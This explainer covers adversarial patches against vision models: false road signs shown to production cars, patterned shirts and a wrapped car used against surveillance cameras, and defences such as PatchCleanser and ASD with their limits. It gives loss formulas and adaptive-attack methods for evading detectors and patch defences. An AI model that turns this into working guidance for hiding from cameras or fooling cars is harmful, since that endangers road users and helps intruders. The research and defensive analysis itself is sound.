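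The results on the cars are compatible with strong dependence, because each combination succeeded either in all three runs or in none. But they don't prove it, because a pattern that hides the sign almost perfectly at every moment would also succeed in every run, and one that often fails to hide it would almost never succeed at such a low speed.

If a hiding attack and a false sign are equally effective at each moment, the false sign has the advantage against a car that can store signs. Dependence between results at different moments changes the size of that advantage but doesn't reverse it. The hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, so it can't succeed more often than it does at its least effective moment. The false sign has to work only once, so it succeeds at least as often as it does at its most effective moment.

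It is less clear whether memory explains the low success rate on the cars. Car 2 had the memory and was the only car the attacks fooled. Car 1 lacked it and resisted every attack, although the scoring may have helped it much as memory would, because an attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign before reaching it. Differences in the cars' detectors or training data could matter as much as memory, but outside researchers can't inspect the software.

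### False signs on newer cars

Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on their four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on two production cars from unnamed brands. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make a picture that a detector reports as a road sign but that people are meant to take for graffiti or an advertisement. In one example, a ghost replaces the word on a stop sign.

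The optimisation uses a loss with two parts. The first rewards pictures that YOLO v5 detects as the chosen sign. The second uses CLIP to keep the picture close to a description of the disguise, such as the ghost, with the description of the real sign removed. Without the first part, YOLO v5 detected a speed limit sign in only 0.3% of digital tests, so a vaguely sign-like design was not enough.

The group printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres across and drove each car past them ten times per scenario. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. A person in the back seat watched the display for a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign. The false signs appeared in 97% of runs overall. This is strong evidence that a false sign can transfer to a car on sale, but it covers only two cars and two types of sign. The group also did not report testing the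 cars with similar posters that had not been optimised.

Part of the attack's success comes from a difference between what people and detectors use to recognise a sign. Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one property missing and compared the detector's responses with those of 100 people:

| Missing property | People who recognised a stop sign | Images in which the detector did |
|---|---|---|
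| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Shape | 35% | 62% |

People relied most on the word, while the detector did best when the word was removed and worst when the sign's shape was removed. An attacker can therefore remove the word and keep much of what the detector uses. But the disguise was far from perfect. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, and only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

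The tests on the cars measured what the display showed, not whether the car braked. In a driving simulator, the false stop sign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never made it stop. Ma and colleagues attributed this to the detector recognising their sign from farther away, which gave the vehicle time to react.

A system that checks its camera against other information might resist some of these attacks. Mobileye told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that autonomous vehicles would also use crowdsourced maps. But Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera. A map could show a permanent stop sign that an attacker has hidden. It would be less useful against a false temporary speed limit, because a car that ignored every sign missing from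 its map would also ignore real signs at new roadworks.

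## Can a printed shirt or car wrap hide its owner from a camera?

Surveillance cameras that look for people and vehicles use detectors, as cars do to find road signs. A pattern meant to hide a person, like one meant to hide a stop sign, therefore has to keep working for as long as the camera can see it.

Hiding from a camera can mean that a detector misses the person, a face-recognition system fails to identify them, or a guard watching the footage notices nothing. Most adversarial clothing targets only the detector.

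### How a detector decides that someone is there

YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked in 2019, reduces an image to a grid 32 times smaller in each direction, so a 608-by-608-pixel image becomes 19 by 19 cells. It predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. Each box gets an "objectness" score, which estimates how likely it is to contain any object, and a probability for each label. The detector multiplies the two and drops every box whose result is below a threshold.

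Suppose the box around a pedestrian has an objectness score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "person". The product is 0.72, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 reports a person. If a pattern lowers the objectness to 0.4, the product falls to 0.36 and the detector discards the box. Unlike the toaster sticker, which had to make one label score higher than another, a hiding pattern only has to lower a score, but it must do so for every box that fits the person.

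The operator of the camera can choose the threshold. A lower one makes hiding harder but also produces more false alarms.

### From a cardboard square to a sweatshirt

Thys and colleagues designed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. They first pasted it digitally onto pedestrians in a standard set of photographs, varying its size, angle and brightness, and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found at a threshold of 0.4:

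| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% figure is true by definition, because the team used YOLOv2's own detections in the unaltered photographs as the list of people to find. Random noise hid about 13% of those people, so covering part of the body accounts for some of the effect.

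These figures are for single photographs, so a system that raises an alarm after one detection in a video would probably catch more people.

In the physical test, the team filmed people holding a printed patch. They reported that it worked "quite well" if held in the right position, but gave no success rate. They suggested that security systems using similar detectors might be vulnerable. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) criticised this as a broad claim based on limited physical testing. The patch had also worked poorly against a detector of a different design, which is another reason to doubt that it would work on an unfamiliar security system.

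Clothing is harder than cardboard because it bends. A team from Northeastern University, MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab tracked how a T-shirt deformed as its wearer moved, then applied the same deformations to the pattern while optimising it. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*, they modelled the cloth with a thin plate spline. In its standard form, this moves a point (x, y) on the flat pattern to a new horizontal position

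x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ wᵢU(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where rᵢ is the point's distance from the i-th of several control points. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical position. The first three terms shift, rotate or stretch the whole pattern but keep straight lines straight. The sum bends the pattern around the control points, roughly as folds do. The method is a form of EOT in which the random transformations include the movement of cloth.

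Wu and colleagues printed their patterns on sweatshirts. Halfacree reports in *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* that the ones designed for YOLOv2, a white-box attack, succeeded about 50% of the time when people wore them.

A single patch on the chest also goes out of view when the wearer turns round, so some designers cover the whole garment with repeating tiles. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) explains that such a pattern survives when the fabric is cut and appears on whichever part of the garment the camera sees.

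### A shirt tested on one open detector

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert used this approach for a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes. *Digital Camouflage* (Weckert, 2026) describes training the pattern with open-source code for all-over textures and testing it on YOLO. Weckert was responding to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin square, where software sorts people's behaviour into normal and suspicious.

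In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter tried the shirt against a detector that drew a box labelled "PERSON" around him on a screen. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away. However, he was not wearing the shirt, and he did not describe trying an ordinary shirt in the same position.

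According to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* (2026), Weckert told the design magazine Dezeen that the saturated colours strongly activate the network's early layers while overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. This is plausible, since a patch can produce unusually large activations in a classifier. Optimisation can find a pattern that works without showing why, so testing his explanation would require varying the colours and shapes separately and measuring the detector's response.

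PetaPixel's headline is also stronger than the artist's own statements. Weckert makes no claim about the Berlin cameras or any other government system, and warns that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. The manufacturer of the Berlin system is secret, so outsiders can't test the shirt on that system.

### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, spent about a year developing noRecognition, a project that uses AI to generate patterns, test them on vision models and improve them. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, he and the YouTube channel Donut Media tested one of the patterns by driving a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in it past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras read number plates and can also describe a vehicle's make, colour and visible damage.

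The camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026). TechSpot quoted Swearingen as saying "We proved it was effective". But Assodigitale reported that this was a single public test and that the project did not publish the camera's alert logs. Without the logs, outsiders can't check what the camera's software registered.

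Some of the publicity made much broader claims. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) said the patterns had defeated 11 open-source algorithms and concluded that they could fool Flock cameras, Axon police body cameras and devices running Clearview AI's face recognition.

The project's own figures, as Assodigitale reports them, are more modest. They come from digital tests that simulated the printing and filming and gave the attacker full access to the models. In the best result on a detector extracted from a real camera, the detector missed the person in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). On YOLOv5, an open detector, the miss rate was 90%. No single pattern worked against all eleven models.

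Swearingen acknowledged this last limit when he told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tested and was now looking for one pattern that works on many of them. Someone wearing the shirt needs such a pattern because they may pass several unfamiliar cameras in one street and can't change clothes for each.

The 61.7% figure is also for simulated clothing, not the wrapped car. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an enthusiastic summary of the project's research, lists the eleven models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. Assodigitale also names Flock's plate readers as targets, but neither account gives a success rate for hiding a car.

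Donut Media's film of the car test, released later, weakens the original claim. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera would save a photograph only if its confidence was at least 75%. When the pattern covered the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

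Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them could lower the score whatever pattern the wrap has. Testing plain vinyl over the same areas would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the covering, but Carscoops describes no such test. The result therefore shows that a heavily covered car can avoid detection by one Flock camera, but not how much the pattern contributed.

### Faces, number plates and human witnesses

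A shirt that defeats a person detector may not affect a system that looks for faces. According to the notes for the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, Swearingen treats person detection and face recognition as different problems. A face-recognition system usually finds a face first and then compares it with stored ones. The printed glasses frames of 2016 attacked the comparison step.

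An older project, CV Dazzle, used make-up and hairstyles to disrupt the first step, finding a face. Adam Harvey developed it at New York University in 2010. In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey describes its target, the haarcascade, as the only face-detection algorithm of its time and therefore a single point of failure. The haarcascade compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as the dark band of the eyes and the lighter cheeks below, and rejects a region that fails too many of these comparisons. Dark paint on a cheek or hair across the nose could make a face fail them.

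Modern face detectors are neural networks that learn their own features from many photographs, so make-up designed to disrupt those comparisons may leave them plenty of other evidence of a face. Assodigitale reports that Harvey now warns that the CV Dazzle looks no longer work. Wearing one today could attract people's attention without making the wearer any harder for software to detect.

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises on live face recognition. They concluded that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of a live system, which suggests caution about digital results.

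A number plate identifies a car much as a face identifies a person. Carscoops describes a clear sticker by the journalist Benn Jordan that leaves the plate readable to people but interferes with software that reads the characters. Swearingen's wrap is instead meant to stop the camera from detecting the car at all.

Neither attack stops the camera from recording, so an investigator can still watch the footage later. Most adversarial patterns also make their owner easier for people to spot. Carscoops joked about how easy it would be to pick the wrapped Yaris out of a line-up. To address this, *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a garment that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until heating units in the fabric make its dyes change colour and reveal the pattern. This makes the wearer less conspicuous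 most of the time, but a person watching the video would still see them.

### Privacy for some, concealment for others

*No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026) reports that Swearingen presents his project as a way to give people control over who identifies them. People have reason to want that control. Jalopnik cites police officers who used plate-reading cameras to stalk their wives, and a journalist detained by police after a camera wrongly flagged his car as stolen. At least 100 American cities have switched off such cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to figures from the campaign group DeFlock in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). Commenting on the vandalism, not the wrap, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that people with concerns should take them to their city council.

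Clothing can also be a visible protest, whether or not it fools a camera. Weckert says the shirt is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. But the security expert Bruce Schneier worried in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that such products are "mostly security theater", and saw no reason to trust them without serious testing. People who rely on them may take risks they would otherwise avoid. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks* (2020), researchers who studied these attacks said advocates had asked about using them where failure could lead to prison.

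The same patterns could help offenders. Thys and colleagues imagined an intruder getting past a security camera by holding up a small piece of cardboard. They noted that an attacker with footage of the scene could optimise a patch for it. An intruder may need to defeat only one known camera for a few minutes, which is much easier than staying hidden from every camera on a daily commute. The patch would be most useful where nobody watches the video unless the software raises an alarm, and least useful once someone has a reason to check the recording.

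Swearingen keeps the strongest noRecognition patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them, Fast Company Middle East reports. This may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it also prevents independent researchers from testing them, which makes the protection harder to judge. By the end of August, the project's crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000, according to the Shared Security Podcast.

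## How well can patches be defended against?

One defence against patches is to train the model on attacked pictures, which Swearingen hopes to prevent by withholding his best patterns. Another is to find the patch and erase it before the picture reaches the model. A third is to change how the system reaches its answer, so that no small region can decide it alone. Only this third approach has produced mathematical guarantees, and they hold only for patches up to a stated size.

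### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training usually prepares a network for faint changes. To prepare it for patches instead, engineers can keep the method and change what the attacker may do. Using the operator A that pasted the toaster sticker into photographs, they minimise

E[max L(A(p, x, l, t), y)]

where the maximum is over the patch's content p and its location l. This training is slow, because the computer has to make new patches as the network changes. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, cite an earlier method of this kind that made a model more robust to patches without reducing its accuracy on clean images.

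Training a model only against faint changes protects it poorly against patches, as Brown and colleagues expected in 2017. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a person detector trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 at each pixel. Its average precision was 95.96 on unaltered photographs and stayed above 93 under two attacks that used faint changes. It fell to 55.46 when people in the photographs carried a patch, and to 9.59 when the patch was larger and bent like a print on a T-shirt.

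A model can also look robust when it is tested with patches made for a different one. ImageNet-Patch is a published set of ten patches optimised against three older networks, including ResNet-18. Kumar and Agarwal pasted them into photographs and tested ten classifiers. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.08% to 29.78%, while that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell only from 85.10% to 82.68%. But when Gu and colleagues made patches for each model separately, the transformer was the easier one to fool. The small drop in Kumar and Agarwal's test is therefore due to the patches transferring poorly rather than to the model resisting them.

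Camera noise can make a patch more effective, even one that transfers poorly to other models. ResNet-50 gave the patches' target labels in 7.04% of cases, but in 30.34% after Kumar and Agarwal added scattered bright and dark specks to the pictures. Specks alone would lower ResNet-50's accuracy, but they are unlikely to make it give the target labels.

### Erasing the patch

A patch is easy to detect if its maker did not try to hide it from the detector. Kumar and Agarwal's best detector was about 99% accurate on COCO, a standard photo dataset, when the training and test pictures contained the same patch.

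An attacker who knows about the finder can optimise against it too, by minimising

L = L_attack + λ · L_find

where L_find measures how strongly the finder reacts to the patch and λ sets how much that matters. Some finders make a yes-or-no decision about each pixel, which gives the attacker no useful gradient. The usual way round this is to run the real erasing step on the picture but compute the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack.

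Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on several erasing methods. SAC uses a trained network to outline patches, Jedi looks for areas with unusually irregular detail, and NAPGuard uses a detector trained to find patches. The group added each method to the adversarially trained person detector and measured average precision, so higher numbers mean a better defence:

| Defence | Flat patch | Patch on a T-shirt | Repeating pattern over the clothes | Camouflage pattern over the clothes |
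|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| With SAC | 55.46 | 9.01 | 26.05 | 40.98 |
| With Jedi | 72.04 | 30.17 | 28.59 | 40.65 |
| With NAPGuard | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 |
| With ASD, the group's own method | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

SAC added almost no protection. Jedi and NAPGuard helped against patches but not against patterns that covered the clothes, where there is no distinct patch to outline.

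ASD uses a wavelet transform to look for strong contrast at several scales. At the finest scale, the transform takes each block of two by two pixels and compares left with right, top with bottom, and one diagonal with the other. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and the right ones 0.8, the left-right value is (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.6. In a block of uniform colour, every value is zero. ASD repeats this on smaller copies of the picture to catch larger blotches, then blurs the areas where the values exceed a threshold (0.17 at the finest scale).

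The obvious way to evade ASD is to keep all of the patch's brightness values within a range of 0.17. This lowered an ordinary detector's average precision to 58.78 despite ASD, but barely affected the adversarially trained detector, which scored 92.71. The most damaging of the group's three adaptive attacks reduced the score for the flat patch to 88.00.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two parts together block every attack, since a pattern with low wavelet values must be faint and adversarial training handles faint patterns. But they prove only the converse, that a faint pattern has low wavelet values. A large area of one colour has wavelet values of zero inside it, however much it differs from what it covers. They did not find a bold, smooth pattern that beats the defence with their attacks, but the proof does not rule one out.

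The evidence is weaker for another recent defence, *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), which is designed to handle several patches at once. It filters the picture by pulling each pixel towards the colours of similar neighbours, then combines a vision transformer's predictions from many partial views by voting. With four patches that each covered 1% of the picture, its robust accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 31.2% for the best of three other methods. However, the patches were always in the corners, and Khanal and colleagues describe no attack optimised against the filter, although SAC and Jedi show why testing against such an attack matters.

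### Letting a patch reach only a few cells

Certified defences prove, for a given image, that no patch up to a certain size can change the label. PatchGuard does this with a network in which each cell depends on only a small part of the picture. If that part is r pixels across and neighbouring cells are s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s cells in each direction, rounded up. With r = 17, s = 8 and p = 32, that is 6 by 6, or 36 of the 676 cells for a picture 224 pixels wide.

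PatchGuard then removes the block of cells with the strongest evidence for a label. In the invented banana example, this would remove the sticker's four cells and leave "toaster" with a score of zero. Even if the defence also removed four banana cells, "banana" would still score 1.63.

The small views used in this approach make the network worse at recognising things. On ImageNet, PatchGuard labels only 54.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and it certifies 26.0% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. These figures come from *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which introduces a defence that works with any classifier.

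### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser covers part of the picture with a blank square, called a mask, and runs the classifier on the result to get a label. It repeats this with 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. The masks must overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture therefore needs 64-pixel masks that start 33 pixels apart.

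Suppose a picture shows a banana beside a toaster sticker. In the first round, PatchCleanser classifies the picture under 36 different masks. With 34 of them, enough of the sticker stays visible that the classifier outputs "toaster". Mask A covers the sticker, and the output is "banana". Mask B covers part of the banana, and the output is "lemon". If all 36 labels had agreed, PatchCleanser would have returned that label and stopped.

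Because the first-round answers differ, PatchCleanser tests each minority answer in a second round. It keeps mask B in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. When it adds mask A, the sticker disappears and the answer changes to "banana", so PatchCleanser rejects "lemon". It then keeps mask A in place and adds each of the others. The sticker stays hidden and every answer is "banana", so PatchCleanser returns that answer. If no minority answer had passed this test, it would have returned the majority answer.

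The guarantee requires that the classifier label the *unpatched* picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Covering the patch makes the patched picture identical to the unpatched one with the same mask. The proof then takes the three ways of returning a label in turn:

1. The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one.
2. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and brings back the right label.
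3. A wrong majority answer can't win by default. The right label would then be a minority answer, and with the patch covered it would pass the second round.

This argument holds whatever the patch looks like, so it also covers attackers who know the defence completely. To certify a test image, Xiang and colleagues check every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which makes 666 pairs for 36 masks. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that pass this check.

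### What the guarantee costs and covers

The table gives ImageNet results, again for a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer that is 84.8% accurate without a defence.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, set for speed | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
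| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |

PatchCleanser barely lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but with 36 masks it takes 672 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel nine metres. Running the masked copies in parallel on several processors would reduce the delay. *PatchCURE* (2023), a later defence, also applies the two rounds of masks to activations inside the network, and one of its aims is to reduce computation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give one image several labels.

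The defender also has to guess the largest patch an attacker will use, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real patch is larger. Planning for larger patches requires larger masks, and certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 test images against a square covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares.

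These limits exclude many of the attacks that worked on real objects. Sharif and colleagues' glasses frames covered about 6.5% of the picture and stretched across the face. A printed poster covers a whole stop sign, and a patterned shirt covers most of a person's body. A mask large enough to hide one of these would also hide much of what the model has to recognise.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for the same patch size with only one round of masks. They place the masks so that exactly k of them cover the patch, then return any label that appears exactly k times. They prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this voting rule is safe. Suppose k is 6, and the classifier labels the image "banana" under each of the six masks that cover the patch. If the attacker can make it answer "toaster" under exactly six of the other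 masks and "banana" under the rest, the rule returns "toaster". A full guarantee would have to rule this out, so the 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

Certified accuracy also describes a whole test collection, so it doesn't show whether the answer for a particular picture is safe. In use, the right label is unknown, so the natural check is whether every masked copy gets the same label as the whole picture. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that a successfully patched copy of a certified image always fails this check, because the whole picture gets the wrong label and the copy with the patch masked gets the right one. PatchCleanser may still return the right answer, but the user can't confirm that it is safe. Zhou and colleagues certified 35.1% of such patched ImageNet pictures, for patches 16 pixels wide, by combining up to four masks.

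### Why a few photographs mislead

Researchers usually test defences by pasting a flat patch into photographs. Zhang and colleagues consider this the harder test, because printing, light and distance usually weaken a pattern. Yuan and Zhang measured how far flat copies differ from printed patches. They attached patches to objects in seven real scenes, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each. They then pasted flat copies into computer reconstructions of the same views and compared how often the classifier gave the target label:

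| Camera position | Printed patch | Flat digital copy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m away, less than 15° to the side | 62.57% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m away, 45° or more to the side | 0.19% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m away, 45° or more to the side | 66.89% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more away, less than 15° to the side | 24.70% | 13.89% |
| All positions | 45.26% | 51.72% |

The overall rates look similar only because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. From close up and far to the side, the printed patch almost never worked, while its flat copy usually did. From the front, the printed patch worked more often than the copy, so the digital test isn't always the harder one.

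A few photographs can therefore make a useless defence look excellent. If they are taken from close up and far to the side, almost no attacks will succeed, with or without the defence. Testers also have to run the undefended model on photographs from the same positions, and allow for other sources of protection, such as a car's stored record of signs it has already detected.

### Does a defended network recognise objects differently?

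PatchCleanser doesn't change the classifier. In the banana example, the classifier still labels 34 of the 36 masked pictures "toaster", so it still detects whatever it detected in the sticker before. The defence only stops the sticker's region from deciding the result. The same is true of Yu and colleagues' cap on large activations.

Certification reveals something about the evidence a network needs, because an image passes only if the network recognises it whichever two areas are masked. The transformer could do this for 62.1% of ImageNet photographs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German road signs, depending on the network. The smaller of their two networks had an error rate of about 3% with a mask near the edge of the picture and 50%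 to 59% with one over the centre, where it can hide the digits that distinguish signs for 30, 50 and 80.

Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on signs partly covered by pairs of masks, often near the centre. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for ResNet-50, so both must have learned to use parts of the sign they had neglected. But using more of the sign did not reliably protect the networks on its own. Without PatchCleanser, the smaller network's accuracy under patch attack fell from 76.1% to 70.0% after the new training, while ResNet-50's rose from 76.6% to 80.7%. With PatchCleanser, the figures were 80.9% and 85.7%, although the attacks were digital and did not target PatchCleanser.

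Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on. Zhang and colleagues found that patches made against their adversarially trained detector had much stronger contrast than ordinary image regions at every scale they measured. The flat patch made against an ordinary detector did not have this extra contrast at the coarsest scale. Adversarial training seems to have made low-contrast patterns less useful to the attacker, but high-contrast ones could still fool the detector.

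## When is it a mistake to treat these failures as curiosities?

Defences against patches reduce accuracy, take extra time, or both, so it matters whether anyone is likely to attack this way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that researchers had exaggerated the threat from adversarial examples. Most of their criticism concerned defences against faint changes to images, but much of it applies to stickers too.

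### A bag over the sign

An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could put stickers on the stop sign, but designing them takes expertise and they may not work on the car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so designers already have to build cars that can handle a missing sign.

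Other popular examples are no more convincing. Printed glasses may fool a face-recognition system at a door, but a guard can compare the wearer with the picture the system matched, so a good prosthetic mask would be more useful to an intruder. If a driver makes a camera misread a number plate, the only result is that a person will look at the photograph.

The same argument applies to false signs. Anyone can show a car a false sign without an optimised pattern, since shops sell T-shirts with speed limit signs printed on them. An optimised pattern is useful only if people must not notice it.

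An attacker can also wait for an ordinary mistake. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. A defence that causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures makes this kind of attack easier.

Whether a defence is worth having therefore depends on how often attacks happen. If it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by c points and raises accuracy under attack by g points, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked pictures, q, satisfies

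q > c / (c + g)

Yu and colleagues' cap on large activations lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on ordinary pictures and raised it by 58.3 points under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the cap is worth using only when more than about 6% of pictures contain a patch, and few systems are likely to meet patches that often. But if an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to 0.06%, or about one picture in 1,600.

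Gilmer and colleagues see some reason to worry about visible patterns. When they changed only the background in images of handwritten digits, leaving the digits easy to read, the accuracy of a leading defence fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the picture also worked, after a median of six attempts and without access to the model. They mention the adversarial patch as a similar attack. They accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. For example, a sticker that looks like graffiti might stay on a stop sign for months, whereas someone would probably report a bag over the sign within hours.

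### What attackers have done so far

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes several real attempts to fool recognition systems, none of which involved an optimised printed pattern.

ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People trying to claim unemployment benefits wore masks, used deepfakes or showed the camera pictures of someone else. Federal prosecutors said a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

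Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about. They found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, for example by cropping, masking or blurring images.

This is what we would expect if Gilmer and colleagues are right. Attackers used what was cheap and available, and they had little reason to prefer a patch that might not transfer. In the tests on cars, most patches didn't. Still, the scarcity of known patch attacks is only moderate evidence that they are rare, because a pattern that hides someone from a detector leaves no alarm to investigate.

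Even careful documents can make the record look worse than it is. The taxonomy's introduction lists people in glasses being misidentified "in high-security settings". Its citations for this and similar cases include the experiment by Sharif and colleagues, who never tried their printed glasses on a real security system.

### Tyres and zebra stripes

The war in Ukraine has produced cruder attempts to confuse machine vision. In autumn 2023, Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base appeared with tyres across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argued that the tyres were meant to defeat missiles that compare an infrared view of the target with stored images. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its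 wings, but gave no figures.

The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Ukrainian drones targeted a cargo plane whose wings were covered with tyres. The attack doesn't show whether the tyres confuse software, because a person steering a drone by video could still recognise the plane.

Pictures of Russian trucks painted with black-and-white stripes appeared in June 2026. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images a drone's classifier was trained on. He thought it might work better than many people realise, but only until the other side retrained its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the pattern. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) notes that the stripes make trucks easier for human pilots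 to see and do nothing against thermal cameras.

The tyres and stripes are improvised disguises that just make an object look unfamiliar, not optimised patches. They show that people with a great deal at stake are willing to try to confuse vision models, but they are not evidence that anyone is using adversarial patches in the war.

### What a high test score can't show

A patch that is of little use to an attacker can still reveal a serious fault in a model. One of the sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues attacked was 95.7% accurate on ordinary test images, but stickers fooled it from most positions, a weakness that the test accuracy did not reveal.

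Test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a cue that happens to work in training also works in testing. If every stop sign in a collection is red and no other sign is, a network that has learned "red sign" will score as well as one that has learned what a stop sign is. Only a test with a stop sign that isn't red, or a red sign of another kind, can tell the two networks apart.

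Even an almost perfect test score may not be enough, because errors can be extremely rare in a random sample and still be easy to find for someone who searches. Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on an artificial dataset in which a network made fewer than one error in 100 million test examples, but an attacker could still reliably find errors. Nobody had shown that the mathematical limit behind this result also applies to photographs.

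A model's high accuracy is good evidence that it will do well on similar pictures, but not that it has learned the intended concept. It is a mistake to dismiss patches when a system's safety depends on the model having learned that concept.

### Errors without an attacker

Models also fail under distribution shift, when the pictures they are used on differ from those they were trained on. Fog, unusual poses and unfamiliar backgrounds can cause errors. Researchers have also collected natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that moving one object in the background of a picture can make a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

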